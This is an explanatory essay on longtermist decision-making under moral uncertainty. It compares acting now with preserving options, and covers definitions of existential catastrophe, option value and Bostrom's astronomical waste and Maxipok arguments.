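# Optimising or preserving the value of the long-run future when the size of the moral stakes is uncertain

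## Two ways to act for the long-run future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in present choices. Its strong form is the view that these effects matter most in the most important choices. Longtermists disagree about how to act on it, because nobody knows how much value the long-run future could contain or which moral theory is the correct way to measure that value. Some want to steer now towards the best outcomes, while others would rather avoid irreversible losses and leave the larger decisions to people who may know more. Much of this debate in ethics and decision theory concerns choices that humanity may get to make only once.

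Governments drafting a treaty on who may own the resources of other star systems could settle ownership permanently, by the fairest rule they can now think of, and build institutions strong enough to enforce it. Or they could ban all claims for fifty years and add a clause under which the treaty lapses unless the next generation votes to renew it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, suggests both temporary bans and renewal clauses of this kind, as well as ways of getting permanent arrangements right the first time.

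There is a case for a permanent treaty on space. A star system may be easy to defend even against a much stronger attacker, so whoever claims territory first could keep it indefinitely, and a failed ban on claims would benefit the people most willing to seize it. But the treaty's drafters may be wrong about how space should be used. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) points out that equal shares could give resources to people who would squander them. On some environmentalist views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the cosmos as a nature preserve, while on views that prize flourishing lives, doing so would lose most of the possible value. Making one of these answers permanent would be a case of lock-in, which means entering a state of society that is extremely unlikely ever to be left.

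### What "preserving" can mean

Optimising here means acting now to raise the expected value of the final outcome. An option's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-ten chance of something worth 50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5.

"Preserving" is a looser word that people use for three different aims. The first is the survival of humanity, meaning intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, including any successors to our species. The second is to keep many ends reachable, so that later people can still choose among very different kinds of society. This has option value, the extra value of keeping choices open because one may learn more before choosing. The third is to save the matter and energy of the wider universe for later use.

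Delaying expansion into space would sacrifice little of what humanity could eventually reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the expansion of space shrinks the volume humanity could ever reach by about one part in five billion a year, or some three galaxies. A year's delay would make up for that loss if it improved what humanity did in each galaxy by the same proportion. Waiting could also make energy more useful for computing. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and space is cooling, so in 500 billion years the same energy might support a trillion times as much computing, unless another physical limit prevents it. But to save the energy of galaxies outside our own small group for that date, somebody would have to reach them within roughly 150 billion years, before expansion cuts them off from us.

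The three aims can conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a future in which small terrorist groups could build a weapon that kills everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If survival without that government has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it 0.95. On these numbers, the added safety is not worth the loss of reachable ends. Saving resources can also conflict with survival, because settlements use resources and, as Ord notes, a civilisation spread over many independent settlements is much harder to destroy. And a dictator could save resources by leaving every other galaxy untouched, while giving nobody else a say in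 how to use them.

Preserving and optimising can share the same aim. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie who will grant humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they would run a serious risk of choosing a future that looked like the best possible one but was in fact dismally flawed. The genie removes every practical obstacle, so this risk comes only from our ignorance about what is good. Bostrom concludes that, if we are that uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer the future accordingly. His reason is an optimiser's, because he thinks a wise and powerful future humanity is plausibly our best route to a future with a lot of value.

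He also does not recommend standing still. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Hovering to save fuel would only delay a crash, so the rocket does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Similarly, keeping our possible goals within reach may require using a lot of resources.

Someone who leaves the treaty open because the next generation will probably write a better one is therefore trying to maximise expected value, just as someone who signs today is. They disagree about which act does so, and that depends on whether later people would choose better and whether the ban would hold. A deeper disagreement is about whether expected value should decide at all. Maximising it can mean preferring a tiny chance of enormous value to a large and certain good, which philosophers call fanaticism. It also requires estimating an act's total long-run effects, and the cluelessness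 objection holds that we have no adequate basis even for judging whether those effects are good or bad.

### How large the stakes may be

Under a given moral theory, the stakes of a choice are the difference in value between its possible outcomes. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it could support at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing all these lives by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10^8 lives in expectation. For the whole accessible universe, he gives a lower bound of 10^34 years of biological human life, or 10^54 years of experience if most future minds run on computers.

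The larger figures are based on a count of galaxies. Ord defines the affectable universe as everything that a light signal leaving Earth now could ever reach. He calculates that it holds between 10^21 and 10^23 stars and about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the estimate is rough. Forethought uses 10^22 stars. An earlier paper, *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005), estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. These are upper limits, and the amount we could reach and use in practice could be far smaller. Spacecraft with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter, and most of that matter is dark or spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be useless.

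The ceiling could change, because Ord's calculation assumes that dark energy, the unknown energy behind the accelerating expansion of space, keeps a constant density for ever. He warns that the limits would need recalculating if it does not. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of more than 20 million galaxies, has since cast doubt on that assumption. When its team combined their results with observations of supernovae and of the afterglow of the Big Bang, they found evidence for varying dark energy at 3 to 4 sigma, according to *ΛCDM* (2025), a review of the standard cosmological model. This evidence is strong, but weaker than physicists usually want before announcing a discovery.

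*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits one model in which dark energy has recently begun to decline. Given the paper's data and starting assumptions, there is a 93.8% probability that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe will collapse. I would not rely on that number, because the best-fitting version of the model does not predict a collapse, and the analysis gives no date for the reversal.

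 A slower expansion could bring more galaxies within reach, while a collapse would put an end to everything in them.

Estimates of the stakes depend on a theory of value as well as on star counts, and they vary far more once different theories are considered. One source of doubt is population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so twenty billion galaxies of happy people are about twenty billion times as good as one such galaxy. On a critical-level view, only wellbeing above some positive threshold adds value, and a vast future of happy but very short lives could be worse than nothing. On "person-affecting" views, which tie the badness of an outcome to its being bad for someone, it is unclear how bad extinction would be, and people who put strong priority on reducing suffering may not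 think it bad at all.

Disagreement about what wellbeing is adds to the doubt. Wellbeing might consist in pleasant experience, in getting what one wants, or in a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today the choice between these theories usually makes little practical difference, since money, health and education help people on any of them. It would matter much more to an advanced civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. Such a civilisation might fill the galaxies with machines in permanent bliss that know nothing and love nobody. This future would be close to the best possible if only experience matters, and close to worthless if the list theory is right.

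There may also be a limit to how much value is possible, an idea known as bounded value. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all free, at peace and very happy, and nature has been restored. If the limit is low, this society might come near it without leaving the solar system. If value instead grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in twenty billion of the value possible.

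### Measuring a future by gambles

Forethought defines these fractions using gambles. Its scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a best feasible future, which is one at about the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A best feasible future is more than twice as good as another future exactly when a 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

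The same method assigns a value to every future. A future has value *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. For example, a future has value −1 if a gamble with equal chances of that future and a best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction. A near-best future has a value of at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future at least 0.5.

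Forethought, for example, gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. Someone with the bounded view would refuse to trade that society for less than an 80% chance of a best feasible future. Someone with the unbounded view would trade it for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

The measure works only for moral theories that can rank any two prospects consistently, as the standard axioms of expected utility theory require. It therefore doesn't apply to theories that treat some pairs of futures as incomparable. Anyone who rejects the axioms, and with them the rule of maximising expected value, has reason to distrust the fractions too. Each theory also has its own scale, so assigning "1" to the best feasible future on both the bounded and the unbounded view doesn't establish that equally much is at stake on both.

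### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares four ways of defining the event that preservers most want to avoid. The simplest defines it as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. It specifies "premature" because such life will presumably end eventually whatever we do. But this definition leaves out outcomes that may be nearly as bad, such as a permanent global tyranny or a collapse from which advanced civilisation never recovers.

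A broader definition counts any event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the future's value. Under this definition, nobody can be sure whether a catastrophe has happened until history is over. Helping a stranger across the road would be a catastrophe if it led, through an unforeseeable chain of events, to a tyranny a century later.

Greaves prefers to ask how much expected value an event destroys. Write *E* for the expected value of the future beforehand, *E*<sub>C</sub> for its expected value if the event were to happen, and *E*<sub>X</sub> for its expected value if humanity went immediately but painlessly extinct. The event is an existential catastrophe if

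$$E - E_C > \alpha\,(E - E_X),$$

where α is some large fraction; she suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. The probabilities are those that the evidence supports. *E*<sub>C</sub> must also reflect what the event would cause, and not what news of it would reveal. If a regime has secretly made itself permanent, the catastrophe is the takeover, and the day the public finds out is only the day it learns of the loss.

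Bostrom and Ord, like most writers on the subject, speak instead of lost potential. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) illustrates a difficulty with this notion, using the example of a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Greaves later develops the example with a chance of about 1%. Suppose that humanity's prospects before the takeover are worth 0.6 on the gamble scale, that overthrowing the regime would restore them in full, and that permanent rule is worth 0. With a 1% chance of escape, the takeover cuts expected value from 0.6 to 0.006, a loss of 99%. But humanity has lost no potential if "potential" means the value of the best future that remains possible, because a best feasible future, worth 1, is still possible.

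Greaves takes this as a reason to reject that reading of "potential". She adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, so on this reading even extinction might not count as a loss. Another reading is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This fails too, because many of the feared scenarios, including tyranny, are frightening precisely because people would not act well. The remaining notion of potential takes account of how likely the good futures are, which makes it the same as expected value. She grants that the argument is not conclusive, and that people who prefer a different rule for decisions under uncertainty can substitute it for expected value.

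Her own definition is an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. "Permanent" excludes a brief burst of terrible suffering followed by a return to normal. The word fits less well if the one-in-a-hundred escape happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would then say that a catastrophe had occurred and that an "existential eucatastrophe", a sudden large gain in expected value, had made up for it. For most purposes, an existential catastrophe can be defined roughly as premature extinction or another permanent loss about as bad.

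The escape hatch also matters for keeping ends reachable, because anyone who wants to preserve options has to consider how likely it is that people could take them. A treaty that could be amended only by a unanimous vote of all nations would leave every future formally open, but most of those futures might be only about as likely as the fall of that regime.

Losses too small to count as existential catastrophes can still last as long as humanity does. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. The world government that made every later century 5% worse would cause such a change, and the damage would be five times the expected loss from the extinction risk it removed.

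## When keeping options open beats deciding now

When a project's later costs and benefits are uncertain, the prospect of learning more is a reason to favour an act that can still be reversed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached this conclusion by studying how a planner should judge a project that nobody can undo. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. The drafters of a space treaty face the same problem when they must choose between a permanent rule and a fifty-year ban.

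### What the prospect of learning adds

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for a single tract of land. In each of two periods a planner can preserve the land or develop it, and development is permanent. Write *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> for the benefits in the two periods, with 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land. The second-period benefits also depend on an unknown fact θ, which the planner learns just before the second choice. Preserving now is then worth

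$$B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}],$$

where *E* is the average over the possible values of θ. A planner who ignored the coming information would settle the second-period plan on today's averages, and would value preservation at only

$$B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}.$$

The first amount is never smaller than the second, because someone who picks the better use after learning θ does at least as well in every case as someone who picked a use in advance. The difference is the option value of preserving. Developing now is worth *B*<sub>1</sub>(1) + *E*[*B*<sub>2</sub>(1,θ)] whether or not information arrives, since it leaves nothing to choose. Learning can therefore raise only the value of preserving. These results do not assume any aversion to risk.

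Zhao's *Real Options and Environmental Economics* gives an example of how strong the effect can be. A project costs $84 and will pay either $5 or $15 a year forever, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10%. The average payment of $10 a year is worth $100, so investing today has an expected gain of $16. But next year the planner will know which payment the project would bring. If it is $5, the income is worth only $50 and the planner won't invest. If it is $15, investing gains $66. Waiting is therefore worth half of $66, discounted by a year, which is $30. This is more than $16, so the planner should wait, even though the project looks profitable today. If the planner learned nothing during the year, waiting would only reduce the present value of the $16 gain to about $14.50.

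In Henry's version of the result, a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible act more often than is optimal, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more will commit themselves less. They varied how much information their subjects could expect, and the subjects' choices strongly supported the prediction.

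The result doesn't imply that waiting is always best. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, calculates how large the immediate gain must be to justify developing now. In a simple case where development looks worthwhile on today's averages, the gain must exceed the probability that the planner will come to regret developing, multiplied by the resulting loss and discounted to the present. Ignoring discounting, if there is a one-in-four chance of a loss of 40, the immediate gain must exceed 10. If no possible discovery would make the planner regret developing, any immediate gain is enough. Similarly, the signatories of a treaty would gain nothing from fifty years of research into the fair division of space if they would vote for equal shares whatever the research found.

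For keeping options open to be better, information must also arrive while we wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the planner does about the land. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* studies the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, produces the information. It finds that the advantage of waiting can then disappear. Space settlement could be similar if founding a society on another planet is the only way to find out how it would develop.

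### Why learning does not always favour restraint

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that the 1974 results cover choices that are all-or-nothing and choices whose benefits rise in a straight line with the amount developed. Many real choices are about degree, such as how much of a forest to cut or how much wealth to consume, and their benefits seldom follow a straight line.

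Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studies the more general problem. He compares two situations that are identical except that in one, a more informative signal will arrive before the second choice. One signal is more informative than another if any decision-maker would do at least as well using it. For an all-or-nothing irreversible act, he confirms the earlier result without restricting the form of the planner's preferences. If it is best to hold off when expecting the less informative signal, it is also best to hold off when expecting the more informative one.

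For choices of degree, let *x* be the first choice and let *J*(*x*, ξ) be the highest expected payoff available once the planner holds the beliefs ξ. Epstein's theorem concerns the slope of *J* with respect to *x*, meaning the gain from choosing slightly more *x*:

- If the slope is convex in ξ, so that its average rises when beliefs spread out, a better signal never lowers the best *x*.
- If the slope is concave in ξ, a better signal never raises the best *x*.
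- If it is neither, a better signal can move the best *x* in either direction, depending on the probabilities and on the signal.

Epstein applies his theorem to a planner who can pave farmland for highways but can never turn a highway back into a farm. A better signal leaves the planner with more varied beliefs, though on average they still equal today's. If *x* is the amount of farmland kept, the marginal value of *x* is convex in the planner's beliefs, ξ, so more varied beliefs raise the expected marginal value of keeping farmland. The planner should therefore pave less when expecting to learn more.

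Epstein's model of saving gives a different result. Someone divides wealth across three periods and will learn, before the second choice, something about the return on later investments. The prospect of learning encourages saving because consumption is irreversible and each saved dollar becomes more useful. But it also encourages consumption today because the saver will be better off later. The net effect depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. Epstein shows that the prospect of better information raises saving if this number is below 1, lowers it if the number is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

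A numerical example of his model shows a small effect. Suppose that the later investment is equally likely to quadruple in value or shrink to a quarter, that first-period savings earn no interest, and that the saver does not discount the future. With relative risk aversion of ½, the prospect of learning the return in advance raises first-period saving from 71.9% of wealth to 73.8%. With relative risk aversion of 2, it lowers saving from 71.1% to 70.3%. If our successors will know better how to use the universe's matter and energy, they may also need less of it, so their wisdom alone is no reason to save more for them.

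Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Narain and colleagues think they are special cases. In simulations that separated dislike of risk from unwillingness to shift consumption between periods, they traced the savings model's failure to that unwillingness. They find that learning still favours flexibility when benefits are simply added up over time, as in a standard investment appraisal. They also argue that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may favour flexibility even where the condition fails.

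Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, are less confident that the result generalises. They point out that the classical theorem relies on payoffs that separate into a part for each period, and on a constraint that makes reversal impossible. When they replaced the constraint with a cost that rises smoothly as a planner reverses more of the first decision, the effect of learning became ambiguous in general. Even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest example, it depended on how the curvature of the cost changed. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) find a similarly demanding condition for goods whose consumption may do damage later. Expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if "prudence", the strength of a person's motive to save against uncertainty, exceeds twice the person's aversion to risk.

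For the long-run future, the case for restraint is therefore strongest for acts that cannot be reversed, such as causing extinction or imposing a regime that nobody could ever remove. A treaty that later generations could amend at great expense is closer to Salanié and Treich's smooth costs, and the prospect of learning does not determine how strict such a treaty should be.

### When waiting can also be irreversible

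All these results compare more learning with less, but whether to wait also depends on what might go wrong in the meantime. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, identifies two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy, with opposite implications for when to act. A government that forces power companies to install expensive equipment cannot recover the money if the equipment proves unnecessary, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and the damage they do to ecosystems may be permanent, which is a reason to act early.

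A hasty choice about humanity's long-run future could lock in the wrong goal, but if humanity delays the choice, a catastrophe in the meantime could leave nobody to make it.

A simple model shows how the two dangers trade off. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and comes from none of the works above. Suppose that humanity must choose a permanent end, and that one end is best. Deciding now picks the best end with probability *p*. Waiting raises that probability to *q*, but brings a risk *h* of a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, and has a fixed near-term cost *c*. The best end is worth *V* and any other end is worth *wV*, where *w* is a fraction between 0 and 1. Then

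$$\text{deciding now} = [p + (1-p)w]V,$$

$$\text{waiting} = (1-h)[q + (1-q)w]V - c.$$

Let *p* be 0.3, *q* be 0.6 and *h* be 0.1, so that waiting doubles the chance of finding the best end but adds a one-in-ten risk of losing everything. If every other end is worthless (*w* = 0), deciding now yields 0.30*V* and waiting yields 0.54*V* − *c*. If every other end is nearly as good as the best (*w* = 0.9), deciding now yields 0.93*V* and waiting yields 0.864*V* − *c*. When *c* is small enough to ignore, waiting is better if *w* is below about 0.71 and worse if it is above.

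| Value of other ends (*w*) | Deciding now | Waiting, ignoring *c* | Highest risk *h* worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30*V* | 0.54*V* | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.65*V* | 0.72*V* | 19% |
| 0.71 | 0.79*V* | 0.79*V* | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.93*V* | 0.864*V* | 3% |

Subtracting the value of deciding now from the value of waiting shows where the reversal comes from. With *c* left out, the difference is

$$\{(q-p)(1-w) - h[q + (1-q)w]\}V.$$

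The first term is the gain from better choices, which falls to zero as *w* approaches 1 because a mistake then loses little value. The second is the expected loss from catastrophe, which grows with *w* because there is more to lose. At *w* = 0.9, waiting would yield only 0.9*V* even if it made humanity certain to find the best end, while deciding now yields 0.93*V*.

People who agree on every risk and probability could therefore still disagree about whether to wait. Forethought scores common-sense utopia at 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, and these scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The size of *w* depends on how much good futures differ in value.

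### What larger stakes change

A larger *V* makes the near-term cost, *c*, less important. If other ends are worthless, waiting gains 0.24*V* before subtracting *c*, so waiting is better when *V* is more than about 4.2 times *c*. At *V* = 2*c*, humanity should decide now. At *V* = 1,000*c*, waiting is better by 239*c*.

But if other ends are worth 0.9 of the best, raising *V* does not make waiting attractive. Deciding now is then better by 0.066*V* + *c*, and this gap grows with *V*. Multiplying *V* by a trillion magnifies the advantage of whichever act was already better over the long run, but doesn't show which act that is. Anyone who argues for waiting, or for acting at once, because the future may contain 10^54 years of experience still has to say something about *p*, *q*, *h* and *w*.

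If *V* is independent of the other quantities, only its mean affects expected value, so uncertainty about *V* makes no difference. For example, a *V* that is equally likely to be 1 or 1,999 gives the same expected value as a *V* of exactly 1,000, provided that learning which it is would not change our estimates of the chances of success, the risk of catastrophe or the worth of the other ends.

Things change if *V* varies together with those quantities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the stakes are modest, with *V* = 10 and *w* = 0.9, and a 10% chance that they are vast, with *V* = 1,000 and *w* = 0. Keep the other numbers as before and ignore *c*. Waiting loses 0.66 if the stakes are modest and gains 240 if they are vast. Its expected gain is

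$$0.9 \times (-0.66) + 0.1 \times 240 \approx 23.4.$$

So humanity should wait, although there is a 90% chance that deciding now is better. Putting the average *V* of 109 and the average *w* of 0.81 into the formula would wrongly favour deciding now, because waiting loses about 3.9 on those averages.

The same reasoning favours deciding now if the two values of *w* are swapped, so that other ends are worthless when the stakes are modest and nearly as good as the best when they are vast. Waiting then has a 90% chance of gaining 2.4 and a 10% chance of losing 66, for an expected loss of 4.4. In both versions, the unlikely case with vast stakes determines which choice has the higher expected value.

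There is some reason to expect the first pattern. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, the best future is enormously valuable and most others fall far short, so a high *V* comes with a low *w*. But the risk of waiting could also rise with the stakes, because the technology that lets humanity settle galaxies might make a long delay more dangerous. If *h* were 60% in the vast case of the first example, waiting would lose 60 there instead of gaining 240, and deciding now would again be better overall.

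In these sums, the modest and vast cases are two possible sets of facts under one moral theory. If they were two different theories, each with its own scale, we would need to find a common unit before letting the theory with the larger number dominate.

### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that we learn something by waiting. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn, along with uncertainty and irreversibility, as a condition for option value. If *q* is no higher than *p*, waiting brings a risk and a loss with no benefit. When other ends are worthless, a small improvement is enough, since any *q* above one third outweighs the 10% risk. If a second period of waiting carried another 10% risk, *q* would have to rise from 0.6 to more than two thirds to justify it.

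Learning must also change what people do. In the model, *q* is the probability that later people will *choose* the best end, so a generation that discovered the best end but lacked the power or the will to pursue it would not raise *q*. Whether later generations would act on what they learn is at least as uncertain as whether they would learn it.

The risk *h* is the extra risk that waiting brings. Any danger that humanity would face equally under both options reduces both long-run values in the same proportion, so it does not change the threshold for *w*. But if a hasty decision would cause conflict, as a contested treaty might, *h* should be lower and could be negative.

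The model also ranks the options by expected value, and other rules can reverse its answers. The "max-min" rule, for example, picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of waiting is a catastrophe on top of the cost *c*, while the worst outcome of deciding now is an end worth *wV*. Since *wV* is never less than zero, a planner who follows this rule would decide now even if other ends were worthless and the risk of catastrophe were one in a million. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* applies the same rule to more standard problems of irreversible choice and gets results similar to those of the earlier literature, though with important differences in size. Expected value is most open to doubt when a tiny probability of an enormous *V* determines the result.

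## The case for preventing existential catastrophe first

Many longtermists would put preventing existential catastrophe ahead of every other way of improving the long-run future. Their best-known argument comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), and it begins with an apparent reason to hurry. Stars are giving off energy that could support happy lives, but nobody is there to use it, and it is being lost. Every year that humanity delays settling other star systems therefore means that fewer of those lives will be lived.

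Bostrom estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy and contains about 10^13 stars. If computers built around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations a second, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at a time. If a life lasts about a century, about 3 × 10^28 potential lives are lost for each second of delay, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. If the supercluster instead held only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, the loss would still be more than 10^13 lives a second.

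### Safety before speed

These figures seem to make faster technological progress the best cause anyone could work for. Bostrom thinks they support safety instead, for reasons that can be set out as six premises:

1. The accessible universe could support an immense number of worthwhile lives.
2. Each life adds value, however many others there are and whenever people live it.
3. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically advance or delay settlement only by years or decades. A delay therefore loses a tiny share of the possible value.
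4. An existential catastrophe loses all of that value, or most of it.
5. Our actions can change the probability of such a catastrophe.
6. We should maximise expected value.

So a utilitarian who has to choose between safety and speed should choose safety. Bostrom calls reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He thinks many other people should agree, including those who value friendship, beauty or noble character, as long as they do not discount one person's good because many others are also doing well.

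His best-known figure is that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He gives no detailed working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the opportunity lasts *T* years and produces value at a steady rate, so that a delay of *d* years loses the fraction *d*/*T*. If humanity would otherwise avoid catastrophe with probability *P*, and the delay raises this probability by Δ, the delay is worth accepting when

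$$(P+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{d}{T}\right) > P, \quad\text{or}\quad d < \frac{\Delta}{P+\Delta}\,T.$$

If *T* is a billion years, *P* is 0.99 and Δ is 0.01, the longest acceptable delay is 10 million years. If *P* is 0.5 instead, it is nearly 20 million years. Ord later estimated that the reachable universe shrinks by one part in five billion a year. If value is proportional to the volume we can reach, the longest acceptable delay at that rate is about 50 million years when *P* is 0.99.

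With *T* at a billion years, a ten-year delay would be worth accepting if it cut the risk by more than about one in 100 million. A risk reduction of one in a trillion would justify a delay of only about nine hours, so Bostrom goes slightly too far when he writes that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its timing.

The number of possible lives does not appear in the inequality, so safety takes priority over speed because the opportunity lasts so long, regardless of how many lives it could contain. That number matters only when we compare safety or speed with helping people now. If value has an upper limit, delay may lose even less value, since a civilisation that started late could still come close to the limit.

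The second premise matters much more. Bostrom says the conclusion holds even with some discounting of future value, but it holds only if the discounting is slight. Someone who discounts the future at 1% a year would accept a delay of only about one year for the same one-percentage-point reduction in risk.

Putting safety first does not always mean slowing down. A delay that leaves humanity without a vaccine or a defence against asteroids could raise the risk of extinction, and then Bostrom's argument would be a reason to move faster.

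People with person-affecting views reach a less definite conclusion. When Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would have taken perhaps 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss he considered roughly comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction is therefore very important to them, but it doesn't override everything else. However, Bostrom also thought any reasonable estimate would give at least about a 1% chance that some people then alive would live to enjoy the settlement of space. They would gain an astronomical amount if they survived that long and could turn the resources of space into ever greater wellbeing. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have to weigh the risk of people dying in a catastrophe against the risk of them dying of old age while waiting for better technology.

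### If we are unsure what is good

*Astronomical Waste* examines what follows if more happy lives make the world better. Bostrom's genie example in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives people who are unsure about that, or about value in general, a separate reason to put safety first, because safety preserves humanity's ability to recognise value and act on it. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability whichever moral theory is true. Extinction would leave nobody to learn what is good, and people living under a permanent tyranny may not be free to act on what they learn.

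This reasoning can appeal even to pessimists. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance that a long future would be good, with a value of 1, and a 60% chance that it would be bad, with a value of −1. The expected value is −0.2, so extinction, at 0, looks better. But if later people would find out which kind of future they faced, and would painlessly end a bad one before it did much harm, survival would be worth about 0.4. Extinction now would permanently remove their chance to make that choice.

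The argument depends on what those later people would do. In this example, survival is better than extinction only if they would stop a bad future more than one time in three. People disagree about whether later generations would use their options that well.

Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), draws on similar concerns to propose an order of tasks. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It could then take its time over the long reflection, a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible choices. Only after that would it try to achieve the best future. Humanity can postpone choosing its ends, but it cannot learn to avoid existential catastrophes by trial and error, because it could not recover from the first one.

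Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. If every century carried that risk, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. If each century we survive has the same value, the future would be worth five centuries in expectation under this permanent risk. Removing only this century's risk would raise that to six. The billions of years in Bostrom's argument therefore add little expected value unless risk falls to a very low level and stays there. This is a reason to prefer lasting protections, such as institutions that can control dangerous technologies, over measures that only get us through the next few decades.

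### Maxipok and Beckstead's objection

Bostrom's 2013 paper condenses the case into a rule called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. Bostrom describes it as "at best" a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion, because there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He also distinguishes it from the max-min rule, which is to choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. No action can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so people following max-min would assume that extinction was coming and enjoy themselves while they could.

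Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, however much they differ in value. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agrees that our effects on the long-run future matter most, but points out that we can affect that future in ways other than preventing catastrophe. Bostrom had shown that safety matters more than speed, but had not compared safety with smaller trajectory changes, which could also last as long as humanity does.

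Beckstead's examples of lasting changes include the United States Constitution. Another group of men could easily have written a different one, whereas somebody else would soon have invented the light bulb if Edison had not. The Constitution still shapes policy and is hard to change. Changes in values may instead last because people who inherit them may see nothing to correct.

Extinction would be far worse than a somewhat inferior constitution. But, as Beckstead notes, the size of a problem is weak evidence about where more effort would do the most good. We also need to know how easy the problem is to solve and how many people are already working on it. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the futures in which it does so have an average value of 0.5. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.005 to expected value, while raising the average to 0.51 adds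 0.008. If both take the same effort, the second is better, although someone following Maxipok would choose the first.

Beckstead therefore proposes the broader principle that we should judge our actions mainly by how they change humanity's trajectory. Preventing extinction is an extreme case of such a change. He thinks this principle gives some support to broad measures such as better education, science and political systems, because the effects of smaller lasting changes are so hard to predict. But he leaves open whether these measures are better than work on specific risks.

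In an e-mail that Beckstead published with his essay, Bostrom replied that we can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until all that is left is "maximize expected good", which is hard to dispute but useless as a guide. He added that many trajectory changes, such as getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state, already count as existential catastrophes. Maxipok also leaves open whether the best way to reduce risk is direct, like asteroid defence, or indirect, like Beckstead's broad measures.

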